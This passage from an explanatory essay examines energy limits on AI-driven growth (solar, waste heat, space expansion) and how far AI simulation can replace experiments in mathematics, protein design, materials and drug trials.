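Solar panels already work, so rapid growth doesn't depend on fusion. Good commercial panels turn about 23 per cent of sunlight into electricity, and a cell made from one light-absorbing material can't exceed about 34 per cent in ordinary sunlight. Improving such cells could raise output per square metre by at most half, though cells that stack several materials can do better. AI may help more by finding cheaper materials. In 2024 a German-led team started from a million virtual molecules, made about a hundred and found some that raised the efficiency of an experimental cell by about two percentage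 points. The cell used perovskites, which are cheap but degrade quickly, so researchers still need long outdoor tests.

AI has shortened some battery research. In 2020 a team from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute looked for the fast-charging method that wore batteries out least. Their program predicted a battery's life from its first 100 charging cycles and chose which methods to try next. It found good ones among 224 candidates in 16 days. Testing every candidate until the batteries failed would have taken more than 500 days. The predictions relied on data from batteries of the same type that had already been tested to failure, so a new chemistry would need some slow tests first.

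AI can spot failing grid equipment and help existing lines carry more power. Software can also check connection requests sooner, but it can't obtain the land for a new line. The IEA estimates that proven uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3 per cent of world final consumption. In its survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using AI.

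### Counting the doublings

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ watts. Sunlight strikes the Earth at about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, and the Sun's whole output, the Type II level on the Kardashev scale, is about 3.8 × 10²⁶. The number of doublings to each is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

log₂(1.74 × 10¹⁷ / 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 13

log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 44

At one doubling a year, roughly the initial rate that Davidson and Hadshar estimate for robots, 44 doublings take 44 years. At 2 per cent growth a year, each doubling takes 35 years and all 44 take about 1,500 years.

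Reaching technological maturity would probably take far fewer doublings of energy supply than reaching this enormous supply, because a civilisation could be mature with one planet's resources. Nobody knows how much energy the necessary research and equipment would take, but supply would reach ten times today's level after only 3.3 doublings.

Energy supply could not double every year at the start, because on Binder's figures American electricity output would take about four years to double and two more to double again. He expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them would damage the climate. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would, at today's production costs, take closer to two years than one to double. If world energy supply followed the American path for the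 first six years and then doubled every two years, it would reach ten times today's level in under ten years and match the Sun's output in 90.

The energy needed to make solar panels suggests a similar pace. A panel in a moderately sunny place takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. If existing panels had to supply the energy to make new ones, doubling their number every year would take about 70 per cent of their output. Doubling every two years would take about 35 per cent, which leaves far more for AI and everything else. Building batteries and power lines would raise both figures.

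### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Averaged over the Earth's surface, this now comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate how much the planet would have to warm to radiate more of it into space:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − a)S))^(1/4) − 1]

Q is waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), a is the share the Earth reflects (0.3), and T₀ is the average surface temperature (288 kelvin). The formula gives these results if none of the energy comes from sunlight:

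| Doublings from today | Energy use compared with today | Waste heat, watts per square metre | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 1.3 | 0.4 °C |
| 7 | 128 times | 5 | 1.5 °C |
| 9 | 512 times | 20 | 6 °C |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 41 | 12 °C |
| 13 | 8,192 times | 330 | 70 °C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of 6 degrees might collapse global biodiversity, and that 12 degrees could make large regions uninhabitable for mammals like us. Their model is deliberately simple and gave somewhat less warming than climate simulations of industrial regions. Fusion would not avoid the problem, since it releases energy as heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel.

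Solar power heats the planet less than other sources because most of the light would have warmed it anyway. With perfect panels, the extra heat would be at most 30 per cent of what other sources release for the same power. A real black panel that turns a quarter of the light into electricity, on ground of average reflectivity, adds about 1.2 units of heat for each unit of electricity. A fusion or fission plant would release two or three, so switching to sunlight would allow only roughly one more doubling of electricity use for the same heating.

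On Binder's slower path, seven doublings would take about 16 years. Heat could therefore stop expansion on Earth within a generation, but energy use would by then be far above what research seems likely to need.

### Leaving the planet

The remaining doublings would have to happen in space, where waste heat does not warm the Earth. Suppose engineers launched collectors like those in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan. Each square metre would weigh 3.9 kilograms and supply about 450 watts near Earth. Matching today's energy use of 20 terawatts would take about 170 million tonnes of collectors, but rockets now carry only a few thousand tonnes to orbit each year.

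The price is also too high. At $1,500 a kilogram, launching enough collector for one kilowatt costs about $13,000. A solar farm on the ground with the same average output costs roughly $5,000, before batteries. Cooling adds more weight, because a spacecraft can lose heat only by radiating it. A one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need more than a square kilometre of room-temperature radiators, even if they radiated from both sides.

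Large-scale expansion therefore depends on self-copying factories in space. The 44 doublings would not form one smooth series, because growth would start again from a single small factory. The Mercury plan takes about 30 years even on its original assumptions, so a total of 44 years is possible only if someone builds the first factory very soon.

### Whether AI brings the limits nearer

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, treat these ceilings as a warning. If demand grows at a steady rate r, the time to reach a limit is

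t = k / r

where k is the natural logarithm of how many times today's demand the limit allows. They calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water at a k of about 10. At 1 per cent growth that takes 1,000 years, but at 15 per cent, a rate they take from data centres, it takes 67.

The formula is sound, but the 67-year figure depends on all energy use growing at 15 per cent a year. Data centres use about 0.3 per cent of the world's energy. If they alone grew at that rate, they would take about 106 years to produce the same heat. Boiling is a very lenient limit, though, and if all energy use did grow at 15 per cent a year, the Earth would warm by 6 degrees in about 42 years.

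Nachtrieb and Smith accept that higher electricity prices, more efficient computing or a shortage of training data could slow AI's growth first. Corbet doubts that a civilisation with a stable population would want much more energy. The IEA expects economic growth from AI to raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, but its estimate comes from productivity gains in existing jobs and leaves out robots that build more robots. Growth of 15 per cent would be slow for an industrial explosion, since output that doubles every two years grows by 41 per cent a year.

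Faster growth means reaching the limits sooner. But these are limits on energy use, and a civilisation could stop expanding on Earth while its technology kept improving.

### Delay or block

The time it takes to connect a large new power plant or data centre would give the earliest evidence of whether energy supply can keep up. If AI planning and robot construction cut that time from several years to one, energy would delay progress only briefly. If electricity supply still grew by 4 per cent a year long after robots could build power stations, reaching ten times today's supply would take about 59 years, and waiting for energy would cancel out much of the time AI was supposed to save.

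Energy would be a lasting block only if no large source could be expanded, including sunlight, which reaches the Earth at 8,700 times the rate people use energy. The most direct test would be to measure how long a solar industry takes to double its output when it runs on its own panels and batteries and makes its own replacement machinery. A doubling time of two or three years would support Binder's estimate. If doubling took more than ten years even with capable robots and plenty of land, and newer designs did no better, energy would limit how fast everything that depends on industry could advance.

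## How much simulation can replace experiments

More chips and electricity would let AI systems do far more thinking, but cells would still divide at the same speed and mice would still take years to grow old. If AI can accurately calculate the result of an experiment, researchers won't have to wait for the experiment to run, and the sceptics will lose one of their best arguments. If it can't, medicine and much of engineering may advance only a few times faster than they do now, however many AI researchers there are.

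### Simulators, learned models and robots

A simulation from known laws calculates what follows from equations that scientists already trust. It can model things nobody has built, but it may need an enormous amount of computation. To simulate a protein, for example, a computer works out the forces on every atom, moves each atom slightly and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps. Exact quantum calculations can need even more computation, because describing 300 particles that can each be in two states may take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which work well for some materials and badly for others.

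A model learned from data finds patterns in past results without working through the causes, and it can be extremely fast. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, announced in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather data and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. But somebody has to collect the data first, and such models are least reliable for cases unlike those they learned from.

A robotic laboratory runs real experiments, and a program uses the results to choose the next ones. It can find things that no existing equation or dataset contains. It can work all night, but it has to wait for each reaction. Sometimes it can collect data during the wait. In 2025 a team led by Milad Abolhasani at North Carolina State University continuously changed a chemical mixture as it flowed through a tube and measured it every half-second, instead of waiting up to an hour for each reaction to finish. This produced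 at least ten times as much data in the same time.

| Method | What it needs | What it can save | What it can't save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation from known laws | Accurate equations and enough computing power | The experiment itself, if the equations cover everything important | A check that they do |
| Model learned from data | Many results from similar cases | Most further experiments on similar cases | The experiments that supply the data |
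| Robotic laboratory | Equipment that can do the work | Human labour and idle time | The time the process itself takes |

### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it shows what AI can do without waiting for physical experiments. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

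Checking has been much slower. Some of the proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof in late November. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

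Those 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but that figure is a poor guide to the true error rate, because nobody has independently checked most of the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one that had been verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

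Lean cannot do all the checking either, because it confirms only that a proof follows from its definitions. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what was intended. Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read one about a favourite problem and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

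OpenAI has been wrong about mathematics before. In October 2025 its researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found existing papers that solved them (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The evidence is much better for a later result on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says that outside mathematicians checked its model's proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. AI can therefore produce new mathematics that experts accept, but nobody knows how much of the October batch they will accept.

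If each of the 722 manuscripts took a specialist a week to check, one person would need nearly 14 years, while 722 people could finish in a week. The delay matters most when later work builds on unchecked results, as the two manuscripts that depended on the sign error did. Machine checking may shorten the delay. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to develop its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

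### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The traditional way to find the shape is to make the protein, crystallise it and measure how the crystal scatters X-rays. This can take months or years, and some proteins never form usable crystals. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, often within minutes. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in a contest whose organisers withheld newly measured structures until the predictions were in. AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, which is less than the width of a carbon atom and about a third of the next best entrant's error. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

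AlphaFold could do this because it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured and deposited in a public archive since 1971. It also compares each protein with related ones from other species, because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together as species evolve. Measuring the archived structures again would cost about $17 billion, at the commonly quoted $100,000 each, and few other fields have a comparable archive.

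AlphaFold has not entirely replaced experiments. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions of protein shapes with X-ray measurements and found substantial errors in about a tenth of its highest-confidence predictions. Even a correct shape doesn't show how a drug that binds to the protein will affect a patient.

AI can also design new proteins, though laboratories still have to test them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a project to make binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. Across 15 targets, more than 20 per cent of the designs worked, but the rate varied from 90 per cent for one target to zero for another. Two outside companies helped test the designs in the laboratory, and binders worked for 14 of the 15 targets, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*.

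Even an unreliable predictor can replace many experiments. If one design in a thousand works, a laboratory has to test about 2,300 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. A predictor that is right about a quarter of the designs it picks reduces that number to about eight. This mostly saves money and materials rather than time, because laboratories can test many designs at once and each test takes as long as before.

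### Materials

In November 2023 DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and that 381,000 of them were the most stable. A neural network screened candidates, approximate quantum calculations checked the best ones, and the network learned from the results. "Stable" means the crystal could not lower its energy by breaking down into other known compounds. The calculations do not show how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful.

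Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is good evidence that some of the predictions are right. But when the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection in 2024, they found little evidence of materials that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained rare radioactive elements.

A robotic laboratory can make the materials. At the A-Lab, run by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. If a recipe fails, a program suggests another. Its creators reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

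Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. In their view, the automated analysis had misread some of the patterns, and about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions had put each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in the real compounds atoms of different elements share positions at random. The A-Lab's creators replied that they had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, but conceded that people could analyse the X-ray data better.

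The same problem arose with MatterGen, a model Microsoft described in January 2025 that proposes materials with chosen properties. Microsoft's partners in Shenzhen made one proposed compound, of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and its stiffness was within 20 per cent of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that researchers had described a disordered version of the compound in 1972, and that this version was in MatterGen's training data. The robots and models produced candidates quickly, but people still had to work carefully to identify the resulting materials.

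Finding out how long a material lasts is harder still. Engineers often heat a sample to make it age faster. As a rough rule, many chemical reactions double in speed for every 10 °C, so a sample kept 50 °C hotter would age 32 times as fast and go through ten years of ageing in under four months. This works only if the heat speeds up the process that would happen anyway. If it starts a different one, such as softening a plastic that would otherwise stay hard, the test gives the wrong answer. A good simulation could help engineers predict which will happen, but they would need some naturally aged samples to check it.

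### The enzyme discovery of September 2026

Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists had asked it to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents searched for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. One agent noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA beside an unusual enzyme that looked like the repeats in CRISPR, the source of the gene-editing tool.

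Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic estimates an expert would have needed weeks or months for the search. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. They found that the virus copies the repeats into a set of short RNA molecules, but have not shown that the enzyme is active or determined what the system does. The enzyme was already known, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, so the claimed discovery is the wider system around it.

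The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen group says it had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Group member Mario Rodríguez Mestre had put drafts of his dissertation and other unpublished work into his private Claude account. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work. He thought the model might have been trained on his material, but considered it more likely that people had guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic disputes his account.

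Without Anthropic's records, outsiders can't settle who is right. If Mestre is right, the episode is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries alone. The database search was still fast, but it isn't the longest part of the work. Someone now has to find out what the system does and whether it is useful. With CRISPR, about 25 years passed between the first observation of the repeats, in 1987, and the gene-editing tool.

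Robots could do some of that laboratory work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. An automated laboratory tested them in six rounds, so the model had to wait for results only six times. The best mixture cut the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent. But the experiments were small variations on one procedure. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots "aren't really close" to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

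Comparisons of speed can also exaggerate AI's advantage. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that in another test, Claude analysed chemical measurements in under 25 minutes, while the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. A chemist would have needed only 30 minutes to an hour for the same analysis, so most of the four days must have been spent on other things.

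### Drugs and the time trials take

New drugs go through three phases of human trials before regulators decide whether to approve them. The times and success rates below are averages for 2011 to 2020 from BIO, an American industry group, and its partners. The times include delays between trials.

| Stage | Main question | Usual number of people | Average time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
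| Phase 1 | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years | 52 per cent |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29 per cent |
| Phase 3 | Do its benefits outweigh its harms? | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3 years | 58 per cent |
| Review | Should doctors be able to prescribe it? | None | 1.3 years | 91 per cent |

The whole process takes 10.5 years on average, and about 8 per cent of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market.

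By August 2026 no drug discovered by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a business consultancy. One of the most advanced candidates is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the companies Nimbus and Schrödinger designed with the help of physics simulations. Its present owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials. In more than half of the patients who took it, the skin had improved by at least 90 per cent after 16 weeks. Human chemists also did much of the design work, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug.

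Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a clearer case. It is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs, and AI helped choose both the molecule and the protein it acts on. In a 12-week Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, the 18 on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. Longer follow-up can also overturn early signs like these. In 2025 the company Recursion abandoned REC-994, a treatment for abnormal blood vessels in the brain, when longer-term results did not confirm the earlier ones.

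A 2024 review led by Madura Jayatunga found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase 1, but only 4 of 10 in Phase 2. Ten drugs are too few to show that AI-discovered drugs do better than the usual Phase 2 success rate of 29 per cent. The figures suggest that AI is good at designing molecules that people can safely take, but that choosing the right way to treat a disease remains difficult.

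Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, with four years of laboratory work followed by trials of one, two and three years. If AI cut the laboratory work to almost nothing, the programme would still take six years, making it only about 1.7 times as fast. This is the 1/s limit again, with s at 0.6. With BIO's figure of 10.5 years for trials and review, the programme would be only about 1.4 times as fast, and any further speedup would have to come from the trials.

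| Change to the ten-year programme | Years left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work takes almost no time | 6 | 1.7 |
| Phases 1 and 2 also overlap, which saves a year | 5 | 2 |
| An early substitute for the final outcome also cuts Phase 3 to one year | 3 | 3.3 |
| Simulation replaces everything except a one-year trial | 1 | 10 |

### Parallel trials and substitute outcomes

Testing many drugs at once can shorten the search for a treatment, although each trial still takes as long. If each drug has an 8 per cent chance of success and the chances are independent, thirty drugs tested together have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one that works. Companies that tested one at a time would need 12 or 13 attempts on average. But if all thirty drugs rely on the same wrong theory of the disease, they will probably all fail. The trials also need enough patients, who are hard to find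 for rare diseases.

Britain's RECOVERY trial shows how fast clinical trials can be under the right conditions. It compared several COVID-19 treatments in the same network of hospitals, and about 100 days after it began, it found that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives. Thousands of patients were available, and doctors needed to follow each one for only 28 days. A trial of an anti-ageing drug would also have plenty of available patients, but doctors would need to follow them for much longer.

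Trials of treatments for slow diseases need an early sign that the treatment is working, called a surrogate endpoint, but a plausible sign can be misleading. In the late 1980s, American doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. Two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. In a trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

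Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, is a better example. In April 2024 a panel advising the FDA voted 12 to 0 to accept trials that measure how many cancer cells remain in the bone marrow. This can give an answer in about a year, while waiting for the cancer to return can take many years. The panel relied on earlier trials that had both measured the remaining cells and waited for the cancer to return. Later drugs can be tested without repeating that wait, provided they affect the disease in a similar way. AI could help find candidates for similar early measures in old medical records, where the long-term outcomes are already known.

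### Chaos, missing data and unknown laws

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, the time it takes errors to double ten times. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because errors in small features grow faster. Meteorologists think detailed forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks, and more intelligence would not change this limit.

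Chaos is less of an obstacle when people only need averages. Climate scientists can estimate how much warmer summers will be in 2060 without predicting the weather on any given day. Drug trials also measure averages, so an accurate simulation of the body might estimate their results even if it could not predict which patient would have a heart attack.

Missing data is probably the larger problem in biology. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested several AI models that predict how a cell's gene activity will change when researchers alter particular genes. None did better than very simple statistical methods. Newer models may, but biologists have no archive for whole cells, let alone whole bodies, comparable to the protein structures AlphaFold was trained on. Brain emulation faces a similar shortage. Robotic laboratories could supply much of the data on cells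 within a few years, but not the data on ageing, because a one-year study, even of a million people, doesn't show the effects of taking a drug for twenty years.

A simulation also can't reveal a law that it leaves out. Physicists can simulate galaxies with various kinds of dark matter and reject those that don't match telescope observations. That can narrow the possibilities, but learning what dark matter is made of will probably require detecting it. AI might find the explanation sooner than people would if only one fitted all the data, but if several fitted equally well, more thinking wouldn't show which was right.

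### Evidence that a simulation could replace a long trial

To test a model, its developers need to publish predictions before the results come in, because a model that matches old trials may have been trained on their results or adjusted until it fitted them. Insilico has tried this with a program called inClinico, and reported in 2023 that 79 per cent of its published forecasts for Phase 2 trials had been correct. But about 71 per cent of drugs fail in Phase 2, so someone who always predicted failure would do nearly as well on a typical set of trials. The program also bases its forecasts partly on the trial's design, which is different from simulating what happens in the body.

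A convincing test of a simulation would cover perhaps a hundred Phase 3 trials of many kinds of drug, including some that act on the body in new ways. The simulation would have to predict whether each drug would succeed, the size of its benefit, and its common side effects. Always predicting success would be right about 58 times. If a simulation was right 95 times, and did as well on the new kinds of drug as on the familiar ones, regulators would have good reason to let it replace some trials.

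Researchers could test a simulation of a twenty-year trial without waiting twenty years by having it predict the results of trials that began long ago and are about to report, as long as its developers had not seen those results. The hardest test would be a treatment that looks good for the first few years and then turns out to do harm. If a simulation repeatedly identified such treatments in advance, without also rejecting ones that worked, that would be strong evidence that medicine no longer has to wait for its slowest trials.
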